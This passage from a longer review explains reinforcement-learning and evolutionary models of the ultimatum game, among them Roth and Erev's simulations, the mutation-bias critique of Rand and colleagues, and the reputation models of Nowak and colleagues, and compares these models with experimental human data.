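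Roth and Erev simulated a reduced ultimatum game with a pie of 10, in which offers and thresholds are whole numbers from 1 to 9. Each player's initial propensities add up to 10. They ran three variants of the learning rule. In the cutoff variant, a strategy is permanently removed once its probability falls below 1%. In the local experimentation variant, part of each payoff (5% in most runs, 10% in others) goes to the strategies adjacent to the one played, so the neighbours of a successful strategy never disappear. The forgetting variant keeps local experimentation and also reduces every propensity by 0.1% after each round, which stops the total from growing forever.

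For example, suppose a proposer offers 3 to a responder whose threshold is 2. With local experimentation at 5%, the proposer's payoff of 7 adds 6.65 to the propensity for offering 3 and 0.175 each to the propensities for offering 2 and 4. The responder's payoff of 3 adds 2.85 to the propensity for a threshold of 2 and 0.075 each to those for thresholds of 1 and 3.

### Why responders learn slowly

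Players learn faster from larger payoffs, so a responder who accepts a low offer learns little from it. Suppose both players start with equal propensities, about 1.11 for each of nine strategies. The proposer offers 1, and the responder uses a threshold of 1 and accepts. Under the basic rule, the proposer's propensity for that offer rises to 10.11 out of a new total of 19, so the chance of offering 1 again rises from 11% to 53%. The responder's propensity for a threshold of 1 rises to 2.11 out of 11, so the chance of using it again rises from 11% to only 19%.

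If the responder had refused, both players would have received nothing and no propensity would have changed, so refusals don't directly discourage proposers in this model. A low offer becomes less likely because it rarely earns anything, while more generous offers earn something more often. When all propensities are equal at the start, an offer of 1 earns the proposer 1 unit on average and an offer of 5 earns 2.8. For the responder, a threshold of 1 earns 5 units on average and a threshold of 4 earns 4.3.

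As in the imitating populations of Gale and colleagues, proposers therefore gain more by changing than responders do, and the responders' gain shrinks as low offers become rare. High thresholds survived in that earlier model because noise kept reintroducing them, but they survive among Roth and Erev's responders because learning nearly stops before it can remove them.

The same arithmetic shows why Best Shot turns out differently. Roth and Erev's simplified version allows contributions of 0, 2 or 4 units. If the second mover responds at random, a first mover who contributes nothing earns $1.88 on average, compared with $0.89 for two units and $0.42 for four. The first mover's early experience already favours the subgame-perfect choice, so the second mover, who earns little, can learn slowly without much effect on the outcome. In the ultimatum game, early experience drives proposers away from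 the subgame-perfect offer before responders have learned to accept it.

### After 100,000 rounds

To see where this process leads, Roth and Erev paired one simulated proposer with one simulated responder, gave both random initial propensities and let them play. They repeated this 100 times for each variant. The table shows the number of runs in which each offer was the proposer's most likely choice at round 100,000.

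| Most likely offer, out of 10 | Cutoff | Local experimentation with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 80 |
| 3 | 19 | 8 |
| 4 | 23 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |

Local experimentation without forgetting gave a spread much like the cutoff variant's. An offer of 1 was the most likely choice in 4 runs at one rate of experimentation and in 6 at the other.

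In the cutoff variant, 35 of the 100 runs had settled completely on a single offer by this point, only three of them on an offer of 1. Some of the 35 had not reached a Nash equilibrium. In one run, the proposer always offered 3 to a responder who would have accepted 2. The proposer could not discover this however long the run continued, because its propensity to offer 2 had fallen below the cutoff and dropped to zero.

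Roth and Erev then ran each variant once from each of five sets of starting propensities, for a million rounds per run. From one of these starts, the cutoff variant settled permanently on an offer of 4 after 801 rounds. With local experimentation alone, 4 was still the most likely offer at the end. With forgetting, the most likely offer had fallen to 2 by round 100,000 and to 1 by round 1,000,000. All five forgetting runs reached 1 with an experimentation rate of 5%. When Roth and Erev raised the rate to 10%, a small number of runs suggested that the most likely offer after a million rounds was more often 2 than 1.

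Forgetting helps players find the subgame-perfect outcome because it keeps them responsive to new payoffs, though it gives them no new information. Without forgetting, a responder who earns 4 units per round has propensities totaling about 400,000 after 100,000 rounds, so accepting an offer of 2 changes the next choice by at most five parts in a million. With forgetting, the total levels off at about 4,000, and the same payoff has a hundred times the effect. Q-learning with a constant learning rate, discussed later, similarly keeps giving weight to recent payoffs.

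So the claim that reinforcement learners never reach the subgame-perfect outcome is true of most cutoff runs, because the strategies needed to reach it no longer exist. Learners that experiment and forget do reach it, but very slowly. When learners experiment without forgetting, every strategy remains possible, but learning keeps slowing down, and a million rounds are not enough to tell where it will end.

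All three variants behave similarly for roughly the first 10,000 rounds. Roth and Erev argue that this medium run, which begins after some tens of rounds in their simulations, is the better guide to human behaviour. One reason is that circumstances rarely stay the same for long. None of the annual labour markets Roth had studied lasted more than fifty rounds without a change large enough to make it a different game. They also point out that once learning has become very slow, weak influences that the model leaves out can dominate, so its long-run predictions are less reliable than its early ones.

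Both are good reasons to ignore the millionth round when the players are people. They are weaker when the players are programs, which can repeat an unchanged game millions of times and whose learning rule is known exactly. For programs, whether that rule includes forgetting may decide the outcome.

### Starting from what the subjects did

Simulations with random starting points show how the game works. To test the model against the experiment, Roth and Erev instead set the initial propensities for each country to match what its subjects did in the first two rounds. Ten simulated proposers then played ten simulated responders, with new pairs in every round. The table compares the results of the forgetting variant, averaged over 100 simulations, with the subjects' behaviour.

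| Country | Subjects' most common offer in round 10, out of 1,000 | Simulated average offer in round 10, out of 10 | Simulated average offer in round 1,000 | Median round in which the most common simulated offer moved from 5 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 400 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Japan | 450 and 400 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 627 |
| United States | 500 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 429 |
| Slovenia | 500 | 5.0 | 4.7 | after 1,000 |

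The learning rule is the same for every country, so any lasting difference between the simulated groups must come from how the subjects began. In Israel, 17 of the 60 offers in the first two rounds were close to 400, and responders refused only one of them. In Slovenia, 36 of the 60 offers in those rounds were close to an equal split and only 12 were close to 400, of which responders refused two. Offers of 400 earned more than equal splits in both countries, but Slovenian proposers began by choosing the equal split three times as often.

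The model fits the Japanese results less well. Japanese proposers had moved below the equal split by the tenth round, but the most common simulated offer had done so in only 16% of simulations. The model also does not explain why Israelis and Slovenians started differently, though it shows how a small difference can persist or grow.

The same procedure worked well for the other games. In simulations of the market game, the highest possible price had become the most common one by round 100 for every country. In Best Shot, simulated first movers had about an 80% chance of contributing nothing after ten rounds when their starting propensities came from subjects who knew both players' payoffs, and just over 50% when they came from subjects who knew only their own payoffs. The simulated players themselves never know each other's payoffs. Roth and Erev suggest that knowing the other player's payoffs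 mainly changes people's first choices, and that both groups then learn in much the same way.

### Do human responders learn to accept?

The explanation depends on proposers learning to avoid low offers faster than responders learn to accept them. The four-country data don't test whether responders are slowly learning to accept low offers, because over ten rounds a group that learns very slowly looks much like one that doesn't learn at all.

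In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) raised the stakes to make any learning easier to see. They ran the experiment in the Slovak Republic, where wages were low enough for a research budget to fund very large pies. Depending on the session, the pie was 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours of wages. As before, subjects played ten rounds against changing opponents. There were 24 responders at the lowest stakes, 33 at the middle and 25 at the highest.

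Responders refused 25.6% of offers below half of the pie at the lowest stakes, 16.0% at the middle stakes and 13.5% at the highest. The difference was clearer for offers of at least 35% but less than 40%. Responders refused 11 of 27 such offers at the lowest stakes, 3 of 31 at the middle stakes and none of 13 at the highest. Even so, three responders turned down offers of 600 crowns, about 25 hours' pay.

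Earlier experiments had mostly found no effect of stakes, and Slonim and Roth show why they could easily have missed one. They generated 500 artificial data sets in which higher stakes made refusals rarer. Standard tests at the 5% significance level detected the difference in fewer than one in twenty data sets when they used only the first round, but detected the difference between the lowest and highest stakes in every data set when they used all ten rounds.

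Proposers responded to these refusal rates. At the lowest stakes, average offers stayed about the same over the ten rounds. They fell at the middle stakes, and at the highest stakes they fell among proposers who had started by offering at least 35%. Slonim and Roth also simulated propensity learners with initial propensities taken from the subjects' first two rounds. Whichever group's initial propensities the simulated proposers had, they learned to offer less against responders from the middle or high stakes and more against responders from the low stakes.

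That is good evidence for the proposers' half of the explanation, since a modest difference in refusals was enough to move offers in different directions. But over the ten rounds, the responders showed no significant change in how often they refused a given share. Slow learning would produce this result, but so would a settled dislike of low offers.

List and Cherry (2000), in *Learning to Accept in Ultimatum Games*, later studied responders with a design that produces many low offers, which gave responders more chances to learn and provided more data for the statistical tests. They found that responders did learn to accept, but only when the stakes were high enough. This fits the propensity rule, in which small payoffs change propensities only slightly. It also gives a reason why Slonim and Roth saw no change, since their proposers made few very low offers.

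Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003) tested the claim about speed more directly in *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, by varying how much experience proposers and responders accumulated. They report that responders learned as predicted and describe this as the first observation of such learning, although List and Cherry had already reported that responders learned to accept offers at high stakes. The two papers make it hard to maintain that people's thresholds are fixed.

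Cooper and Dutcher, however, pooled data from seven papers and found that responders with more experience refused low offers more often, which is a serious problem for the propensity rule. Under the basic version of the rule, the chance that a responder accepts a given offer can never fall on average from one round to the next. An offer that earns a responder something under a high threshold would also do so under every lower one, so experience on average either favours lower thresholds or leaves the balance unchanged. Bad luck can make an individual responder more demanding, but it should not produce a general trend in the pooled data.

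Cooper and Dutcher also found that people were less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been large. This looks like disappointment and fits their conclusion in favour of reciprocity, but it is weaker evidence against learning than the trend is, because the propensity rule can produce a similar pattern. If a responder with equal initial propensities first receives an offer of 2, the chance of accepting another 2 rises from 22% to 25% on average, since only low thresholds could have earned anything. If the first offer is 9, the responder accepts it whatever the threshold, and the chance of accepting a 2 stays at 22% on average.

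The two sets of findings may differ because the money is too little to outweigh resentment in ordinary laboratory games but enough to do so when the stakes are high. None of these experiments settles the question, but they suggest that slow learning is at most part of the reason people refuse low offers.

### A hundred rounds with the same few opponents

Ten rounds might be too few for human responders to start accepting lower offers. In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) had 128 students in Jena play 100 rounds. The students played in groups of four proposers and four responders, whom the computer paired at random each round. Proposers chose an offer out of 10 points while responders chose a threshold, and then both players in a pair saw both numbers. Half of the groups also saw the median offer and median threshold of the other three pairs.

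Over the whole session, proposers offered 4.97 points on average and responders demanded 4.79. About 60% of choices were consistent with an equal split at the start, and this share rose during the first half of the session. The extra information about other pairs made little difference. Of the 128 students, 48 (27 proposers and 21 responders) insisted on the equal split throughout.

Among the others, proposers reacted more strongly to the previous round than responders did. Avrahami and colleagues measured regret as the amount a player could have gained by choosing differently, and correlated it with the player's next change of offer or threshold. The correlation was just over 0.5 for proposers and just under 0.3 for responders. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because proposers' regrets varied more, but the direction of the difference agrees with Roth and Erev's account.

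The last few rounds don't fit the reinforcement-learning account. Responders suddenly lowered their thresholds as the end approached, and few proposers took advantage. A propensity learner doesn't take into account how many rounds remain, so it would not change its behaviour at that point. These responders appear to have kept their thresholds high partly to influence proposers, which is closer to building a reputation than to slow learning. Each responder faced the same four proposers repeatedly, and every proposer saw the threshold after the round.

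Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, acknowledge a similar limit. Their simple learning models leave out how a choice now may change others' later behavior, and they fail when people can teach each other. They describe an experiment by Danieli on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Pairs who stayed together for 300 rounds were cooperating 65% of the time by the end, compared with 15% for players who were re-paired within groups of four after every round. The simple models predict a decline in cooperation, so they fit the second group but not the first.

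Roth and Erev's simulations from random starting points pair the same two players for up to a million rounds. They therefore show what the propensity rule does, but they are a poor forecast of how two people who met that often would play. They are a better guide to two programs that learn by adding up payoffs.

### What a proposer can infer from acceptance

Under the propensity rule, players learn nothing about strategies they didn't use. A proposer with a little common sense could reason that a responder who accepts an offer of 2 would presumably have accepted 3, and that one who refuses 2 would also have refused 1. *Does Reasoning Enhance Learning?* (Vriend, 1996) showed that such reasoning can move proposers further from the subgame-perfect outcome.

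A proposer whose offer is accepted can infer that higher offers would be accepted too, but learns nothing about lower ones. Suppose the pie is 6, the responder accepts everything, and the proposer tries each whole-number offer from 0 to 6 once. If the amount the proposer keeps reinforces only the offer made, the offers from 0 to 6 end with 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 units of reinforcement, and the proposer favours an offer of 0.

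Now let the proposer also give credit to every higher offer that would have succeeded. An offer of 0 still gets credit once, but an offer of 1 gets it twice, an offer of 2 three times, and so on. For a pie of size Π, the total for an offer of x is

r(x) = (x + 1)(Π − x)

With a pie of 6, the totals for offers of 0 to 6 are 6, 10, 12, 12, 10, 6 and 0. The proposer now favours offers of 2 and 3, just below or at an equal split, even though the responder would have accepted an offer of 0. Neither fairness nor fear of refusal plays a part. If responders do refuse some low offers, those offers receive even less credit and the bias grows.

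The result depends on adding up payoffs. If a proposer instead averaged the payoffs for each offer, an offer of 0 would average 6 and an offer of 3 would average 3, and the bias would disappear. Vriend doubts that people learn this way, because they would have to remember how many times they had credited each offer with a payoff, including the times they only imagined making it. Q-learning agents estimate something like an average, so they should not share this bias.

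Vriend looks only at proposers. A responder can infer more than a proposer, because a single offer shows what every threshold would have earned. A responder who refuses 1 unit could then credit the threshold that would have accepted it, and would learn faster as long as some proposers still made such offers. But if every proposer offers 4, the responder would credit all thresholds from 1 to 4 equally, and so cannot learn in this way to accept offers below 4.

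## Random mutation in finite populations, and whether mutation bias produces the result

Gale and colleagues treat their populations as so large that the effects of chance average out. In a small population, a strategy can spread by chance even if it earns less than its rivals. In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) simulated populations of 100 with random mutation. At some settings, the average offers and thresholds matched those of human subjects. Akdeniz and van Veelen later showed that much of this match comes from how the model generates mutants. They also found that human thresholds follow a different pattern from the one noise alone produces.

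### A population of 100

Each individual has an offer p and a minimum acceptable offer q, both between 0 and 1, where 1 is the whole pie. Everyone plays everyone else twice, once in each role. One individual then reproduces, and another, picked at random, dies. An individual's chance of reproducing is proportional to exp(wπ), where π is its average payoff and w is the intensity of selection. The offspring usually copies its parent, but with probability u, the mutation rate, it gets a new p and q, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

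The intensity of selection, w, determines how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. An individual that earns 0.1 more than another is 2.7 times as likely to reproduce if w is 10, about 11% more likely if w is 1, and 1% more likely if w is 0.1. Rand and colleagues also read the model as a description of imitation. In that reading, selection is weak if people can't easily tell who is doing well, or if this game contributes little to their overall success. Mutation represents trying something at random or misreading what another person does.

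In simulations of 100 million generations, offers and thresholds both averaged about 0.5 when selection was very weak. Both fell towards 0 as selection grew stronger, but thresholds fell faster, so proposers on average offered more than responders demanded. At intermediate settings, the average offer was between 0.3 and 0.5 and the average threshold between 0.2 and 0.35, which are the ranges Rand and colleagues take from experiments. With more mutation, selection had to be stronger to produce these averages.

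They also tested the model on 140 people recruited online, who played for 40 cents. Subjects who said it was hard to tell which people in their daily lives were successful made higher offers and higher demands, as the model predicts for weak selection. Those who considered first impressions unreliable made higher offers but not significantly higher demands, as the model predicts for frequent mutation. This is weak support because the two survey answers only loosely measure selection and mutation, and the correlations could have many other causes.

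### How refusal can pay when mutants are rare

Rand and colleagues worked out mathematically which strategy is most common when selection is very weak. The answer depends on Nu, the population size multiplied by the mutation rate.

If mutants are rare, the population rarely contains more than two strategies at once, so a strategy succeeds by outearning a single rival. Suppose one strategy offers and demands 0.3 while the other offers and demands 0.2. When they play each other in both roles, the first earns 0.7 and the second earns 0.3, because the first refuses the second's offer. If the first had accepted, it would have earned 0.9 and its rival 1.1. Refusing therefore reduces the first strategy's earnings by 0.2 and its rival's by 0.8.

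In general, a strategy that offers and demands x outearns every less demanding strategy of the same kind by 1 − 2x. Raising x means outearning more rivals, but by a smaller margin. Averaged over rivals spread evenly from 0 to 1, the advantage is

2x − 3x²

which is greatest when x is one-third. Rand and colleagues show that an offer and threshold of one-third remain the most common pair when strategies may offer more or less than they demand.

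If mutants are frequent, many strategies are present at once, and the best one is whatever earns most against a random opponent. That strategy offers a half and has a threshold of 0, since refusing only loses money. At intermediate mutation rates with Nu greater than 1, the most common offer is (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and the most common threshold is 1/(2 + Nu). With N = 100 individuals and a mutation rate of u = 0.1, the offer is 0.46 and the threshold is 0.08.

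### Mutants that average one-half

Akdeniz and van Veelen object to the uniform distribution of mutants. If everyone in a population has a threshold of 0.2, four in five mutants have a higher threshold, and the average mutant's is 0.5. Mutation therefore raises the average threshold whenever selection has pulled it below 0.5, and does the same to offers. If every newcomer were a mutant, both averages would be 0.5 however strong selection was, because newcomers would inherit nothing from their parents.

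In Akdeniz and van Veelen's version, a mutant's offer or threshold differs from its parent's by at most 0.1, with increases and decreases equally likely. A change that would go below 0 or above 1 stops at the limit. This "local" mutation has no bias between 0.1 and 0.9 and only a little near the edges, whereas the original "global" mutation can produce any value. They also made the whole population reproduce at once and let offers and thresholds mutate separately, but neither change made much difference.

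With local mutation, average offers and thresholds were considerably lower, and selection had to be weaker to bring them up to human levels. When w was 1 or 10, they stayed below human levels even if every newcomer was a mutant. When w was 0.1, they reached those levels only at very high mutation rates.

Local mutation also produced a clearer gap between offers and thresholds when selection was strong and mutation was frequent. Most thresholds then lie close together, so a proposer who offers slightly more than the average threshold avoids many refusals. Under global mutation, mutants' thresholds are so scattered that few additional responders accept a slightly higher offer.

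Rand and colleagues do not appear to have replied to this criticism, but they had already addressed part of it in their 2013 paper by repeating the simulations with mutants that resembled their parents. The results were "qualitatively similar", with thresholds above 0 and offers above thresholds. Under this mutation rule, the mutants of a parent with a threshold of 0.2 have an average threshold of about 0.21, so little bias remains. The two papers therefore agree on the direction of the effect, but the criticism concerns its size, which matters because Rand and colleagues had claimed a numerical match with human behaviour.

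### The 1995 model with smaller steps

Akdeniz and van Veelen made the same change to the replicator model of Gale and colleagues. Their version has 50 possible offers, and a mutant moves at most two places up or down. Again, reaching the same average offers and thresholds took much more noise than with global mutation. They conclude that mutation bias was the main force in the original model too.

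This conclusion is better supported for high noise than for the low noise that Gale and colleagues mostly studied. Akdeniz and van Veelen scale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 40, which makes selection about forty times weaker at the same noise level. The lowest noise level in their examples with local mutation is 0.25, which, adjusted for scale, is more than a hundred times the highest level in Gale and colleagues' table.

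When noise is low, the starting point matters more. Without any noise, the replicator equations led from a uniform start to an offer of 9. Mutation bias cannot explain that result, although a uniform start already includes many high thresholds. Akdeniz and van Veelen also find several stable outcomes when noise is low. With global mutation, a pie of 50 and a noise level of 0.05, the most common offer can settle at 7.5, 8.5 or 9.5.

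Whether the bias is a flaw depends on what the model is for. There is no obvious reason why a mutant in human evolution should be equally likely to demand 5% or 95% of the pie, so an explanation of human fairness should not rest on that assumption. A learning program that explores by choosing any available action at random does have this bias, so the effects of the bias are part of how the program behaves.

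### Any average up to one-half

Weak selection causes a separate problem that local mutation does not remove. If payoffs have no effect, a move from 0.2 to 0.3 is as likely as its mirror image, a move from 0.8 to 0.7, so offers and thresholds must both average one-half over a long enough run. Very strong selection brings both close to 0. A modeller can therefore obtain any average in between by choosing the selection strength w, so an average offer of 0.4 is weak evidence that the model is right.

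*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) simulates players who meet repeatedly and finds a similar loss of information. When selection is weak, the level of fairness hardly depends on population size or on how much players value future rounds, because chance outweighs payoffs.

Long-run averages can also hide behaviour very unlike that of people. When Akdeniz and van Veelen set both w and the mutation rate to 0.001, nearly everyone had the same strategy at any given time, but over time that strategy ranged all the way from 0 to 1. Offers and thresholds moved almost independently, so the average threshold was above the average offer nearly half the time. In humans, by contrast, behaviour varies a lot within groups and much less between them. In cross-cultural experiments, offers also tend to follow what local responders will accept.

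More frequent global mutation keeps the averages steady but spreads individual thresholds almost evenly from 0 to 1, which also differs from human data.

Rand and colleagues considered a "pessimistic interpretation", in which selection always favours selfishness and chance only moves the average towards a half. They answer that the most common strategy, and not just the average, has a positive offer and a positive threshold unless selection is too strong. This is a fair reply to the claim that only the average moves, but the most common combination of offer and threshold need not include the most common threshold.

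### How common each threshold should be

The formula that Rand and colleagues derive for very weak selection shows the difference. The frequency of a pair (p, q) differs from the average in proportion to

I − (2 + Nu)p² − (1 + Nu/2)q² + (1 + Nu)p + q − ½

where I is 1 if the offer p is at least as high as the threshold q, and 0 otherwise. To find how common a threshold is regardless of the offer that accompanies it, average the expression over all offers. The term I becomes 1 − q, which cancels the + q, so the threshold now appears only in −(1 + Nu/2)q². Thresholds therefore become steadily rarer from 0 upwards, even when the most common pair has a threshold of one-third. A threshold of one-third does well in combination with an offer of one-third, but low thresholds appear in more combinations that do reasonably well.

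Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that this pattern holds much more widely. If refusing an offer can only lower a responder's payoff, selection favours lower thresholds, however strong the noise. Noise can raise the average threshold, but higher thresholds should still be less common than lower ones.

To test this, they combined eight experiments in which 2,545 people stated in advance which offers they would accept. More people had thresholds above a quarter and up to half of the pie than below a quarter, and 0 was far from the most common choice. This is a much stronger test than Rand and colleagues could have made in 2013, when they found only a few published distributions of thresholds, which disagreed about the shape.

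The result is good evidence against the idea that balanced noise alone explains why people refuse offers, but it does not rule out every learning model that lacks a reward for refusing. The prediction assumes that noise produces all thresholds equally often or shifts them in small steps, whereas Gale and colleagues suggest that people may bring habits from other kinds of bargaining. If many of those habits favour an equal split, thresholds near a half could be common, but mostly because of what people learned in other bargaining.

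The prediction also applies to populations that have had time to settle. Roth and Erev's learners begin with propensities taken from human subjects and may stay close to those initial propensities for thousands of rounds. If high thresholds are common at the start, they can still be common in the medium run.

### People who make mistakes about money

Perhaps people care only about money but make mistakes in pursuing it. Economists model such players with quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player sometimes errs but chooses better-paying options more often than worse ones, given how often the others err. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff). Choices are completely random if λ is 0, and the players approach a Nash equilibrium as λ grows. Several kinds of noisy learning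 lead to such an equilibrium, including one in which players make small changes that usually raise their payoffs.

Akdeniz and van Veelen apply the idea to the ultimatum game in two ways. In the first, the responder sees an offer x and chooses between x and nothing. The probability of accepting is

exp(λx) / [exp(λx) + 1]

Whatever λ is, a responder accepts an offer of 0 half the time and any positive offer more than half the time. If λ is 8, for example, a responder accepts an offer of 0.1 with probability 69%. These mistakes give proposers a reason to be somewhat generous, but the offer that earns a proposer the most never exceeds about 22% of the pie.

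The prediction fails for low offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen fitted a curve to 1,496 responses from experiments in which responders reacted to an actual offer. On that curve, responders accept an offer of 0 about 26% of the time and refuse offers below about 14% of the pie more often than not. A person who cares only about money might refuse 10% of the pie by mistake, but should not do so most of the time.

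In the second version, the responder chooses a threshold before knowing the offer. Lower thresholds always earn at least as much on average, so this version also predicts that higher thresholds are steadily rarer. The choices of the 2,545 responders contradict this prediction in the same way.

### Costly mistakes and cheap ones

The basic asymmetry between proposers and responders still holds. Selection removes mistakes that greatly reduce payoffs faster than mistakes that reduce them slightly, and with local mutation this is enough to keep offers and thresholds above 0.

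Akdeniz and van Veelen consider the effect real but too small to explain human behaviour. They add that it could not explain why people return money in trust games, where the second player can keep what the first has sent. They leave open explanations in which responders get better offers because they are willing to refuse.

Schank and Miller (2026), whose paper is also titled *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, obtained similarly modest offers with a different kind of selection. Their agents reproduce after collecting enough resources from the game, so there is no intensity of selection to adjust. In populations of 10,000 where anyone could meet anyone, offers averaged about 0.2 and thresholds about 0.11 after a random start. If everyone began by offering and demanding 0, offers rose only to about 0.1, the smallest positive amount allowed. As in the model of Gale and colleagues, the outcome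 depended on the starting point. Schank and Miller put the human averages at 0.415 for offers and 0.271 for thresholds.

Schank and Miller came close to the human averages by dividing the population into small groups and requiring a minimum interval between births. Groups with fewer refusals wasted fewer resources and grew faster, and the interval limited how much an agent could gain from making low offers. When they raised the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.1 in groups of at most 20, the averages stayed close to the human ones, but responders refused over 27% of offers of half or more, compared with about 4% in experiments with people. They see this as support for Akdeniz and van Veelen's view that a model should match the distribution of behaviour as well as the averages.

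However, their own model's results depend on its settings. When agents needed 6% fewer resources to reproduce and the interval between births was at its longest, average offers in the smallest groups rose to 0.87. With similar surpluses in larger groups, offers often fell to the levels found in populations without groups.

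## Populations in which a responder's past refusals are known

In most of the models so far, a responder who refuses an offer only loses money. But refusing can protect future income if later proposers can find out what the responder has accepted, because a responder who takes a low offer may then get low offers from them too. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, simulated populations with and without such information. Offers fell close to zero without it and rose close to an equal split when there was enough of it, although a restriction on the allowed strategies kept them from going higher.

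### When refusing an offer of 1 pays

Suppose the pie is 10 and proposers normally offer 4, but one proposer offers 1. If the responder accepts, each later proposer hears about it with probability f, and those who hear also offer 1. Accepting therefore earns 1 unit now and loses 3 units in each later game with an informed proposer. Over n later games the expected loss is 3fn, so refusing is better if

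3fn > 1

With ten later games to play, a responder earns more overall by refusing the offer if more than one proposer in 30 would hear that it had accepted. The table below shows the same calculation for other offers.

| Offer refused, when the usual offer is 4 | Share of proposers who must hear, with 10 later games | With 50 later games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 30% | 6% |

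Refusal therefore protects a responder against very low offers at a small loss, but the loss is larger when the offer is only slightly low. A responder who refuses 3, for example, gives up 3 units to avoid losing 1 unit in some later games.

The calculation also assumes that proposers are already fairly generous. If everyone offers 1, a responder loses nothing by being known to accept 1. Refusing would then benefit the responder only if proposers raised their offers to people they expected to refuse 1.

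### Information in a game with two offers

Nowak and colleagues begin with a pie of size 1 and two possible offers, high (h) and low (l), both below one-half. Everyone plays both roles. Some individuals offer low and accept anything, some offer high and accept anything, and some offer high and refuse low offers. A fourth type, which offers low but refuses low offers, soon dies out.

Without information about past refusals, responders who accept low offers slowly replace those who refuse them, until low offers take over. The same can happen in the minigame of Gale and colleagues when responders have too little noise. Nowak and colleagues consider only mutants who make low offers, so mutation adds no new responders who refuse them.

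Now suppose that proposers who usually offer high sometimes recognize a responder who would take less, and reduce their offer. Let a be the average reduction for such responders. A refuser then earns a more than an accepter when facing a high-offering proposer, and l less when facing a low-offering one. If a share z of proposers offer low, refusing pays when

a(1 − z) > lz

For example, suppose the high offer is 0.4, the low offer is 0.1, and a proposer who recognizes an accepter offers only 0.1. If 10% of proposers always offer low, refusing low offers earns more than accepting them once proposers recognize accepters in about one encounter in 27. If only 1% always offer low, about one encounter in 300 is enough. The share of informed encounters needed has no fixed minimum, because it shrinks to zero as proposers who always offer low disappear.

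Information about past refusals matters mainly because it stops accepters from gradually replacing refusers. In a population that contains only refusers who offer high and accepters who offer low, the refusers take over even without information if their initial share is above h, which is 40% in the example. An average reduction of 0.05 lowers this threshold only slightly, to 35%. Both outcomes remain stable, so the starting point still matters, but Nowak and colleagues argue that random disturbances favour the high offer in the long run.

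### The full range of offers

Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, explain how offers and thresholds fall together when proposers can offer any share from 0 to 1 and don't know responders' past refusals. When offers are safely above everyone's threshold, proposers gain by offering less. Once offers are low enough for some responders to refuse them, selection raises offers a little and lowers thresholds. Offers can then fall again, and the cycle repeats until both are near zero.

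The result changes if each individual must offer exactly what it demands. If an individual whose offer and demand are both p raises them slightly, it gains about 1 − p from each additional responder who accepts its offer and loses about p from each additional proposer whose offer it now refuses. The gain is larger as long as p is below one-half, so offers rise to about an equal split even without reputation. Page and Nowak report that even a small fraction of players who offer what they demand is enough to produce fairness.

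In the simulations by Nowak and colleagues, offers and thresholds can differ. Each of 100 individuals plays about 50 games per generation in each role, and offspring inherit their parent's offer and threshold with changes of at most 0.005. Each accepted deal becomes known to a fraction of the population. A proposer offers the smaller of its usual amount and the lowest amount it knows the responder has accepted. One time in ten, proposers try a slightly reduced offer to test whether the responder will take less.

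Only acceptances become known, so a responder has a tough reputation until proposers hear that it accepted a low offer. This reputation is easy to lose, because even if only 5% of proposers hear of each acceptance, about 40% will have heard of at least one after ten low offers are accepted. This helps explain why offers and acceptance thresholds rose both when more individuals heard of each deal and when everyone played more games. When enough individuals heard of each deal, offers and thresholds were both close to one-half, with thresholds slightly lower.

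However, Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies whose offer and threshold add up to no more than 1. They reasoned that people should not demand more as responders than they keep as proposers. In a population where everyone accepts everyone else's offers, this rule makes one-half the highest possible threshold. They acknowledge in a note that, without the rule, proposers who knew every threshold would end up offering almost the whole pie. The simulations are therefore good evidence that information raises thresholds, but they do not explain why thresholds would stop at one-half.

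### Without the restriction

Akdeniz and van Veelen removed that rule and several others. In their version, a proposer knows the responder's exact threshold with probability s, from past behaviour or some other sign. Nowak and colleagues' proposers could only reduce their usual offer, so a responder with a tough reputation could avoid a cut but not get a higher offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen let informed proposers offer more than usual. The highest threshold an informed proposer will meet is a separate trait that evolves with the usual offer and the responder's threshold.

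When proposers never know responders' thresholds (s = 0), the model is the same as a version of Rand and colleagues' simulations with small mutations, and offers and thresholds stay low. As s rises, thresholds rise because demanding responders get better offers from informed proposers. Uninformed proposers also raise their offers, since they meet the same demanding responders. When s reaches 1, the result is the mirror image of the result without information and is close to the responder-commitment outcome.

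The outcome a population settles on depends on how often proposers know the responder's past refusals. It can fall anywhere from the split that most favors the proposer to the one that most favors the responder, so neither reputation nor evolution leads specifically to an even split.

### Meeting the same proposer again

A responder who meets the same proposer repeatedly doesn't need a reputation with anyone else. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, proposers offer either half the pie or a low amount, and responders simultaneously state a high or low demand. A "complier" copies the other player's last move. A complying responder first demands half, then whatever the proposer last offered, while a tough responder always demands half.

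Suppose a proposer makes low offers to a complying responder in every round. The responder refuses the first one and accepts the rest. If each round leads to another with probability δ, the proposer averages δ(1 − l) per round, compared with 1 − h from always offering half. Low offers therefore pay if

δ > (1 − h)/(1 − l)

If the low offer is 5% of the pie, δ must exceed 0.53, so players must expect to meet just over twice. A responder who gives in after one refusal deters low offers only if the relationship is likely to end soon.

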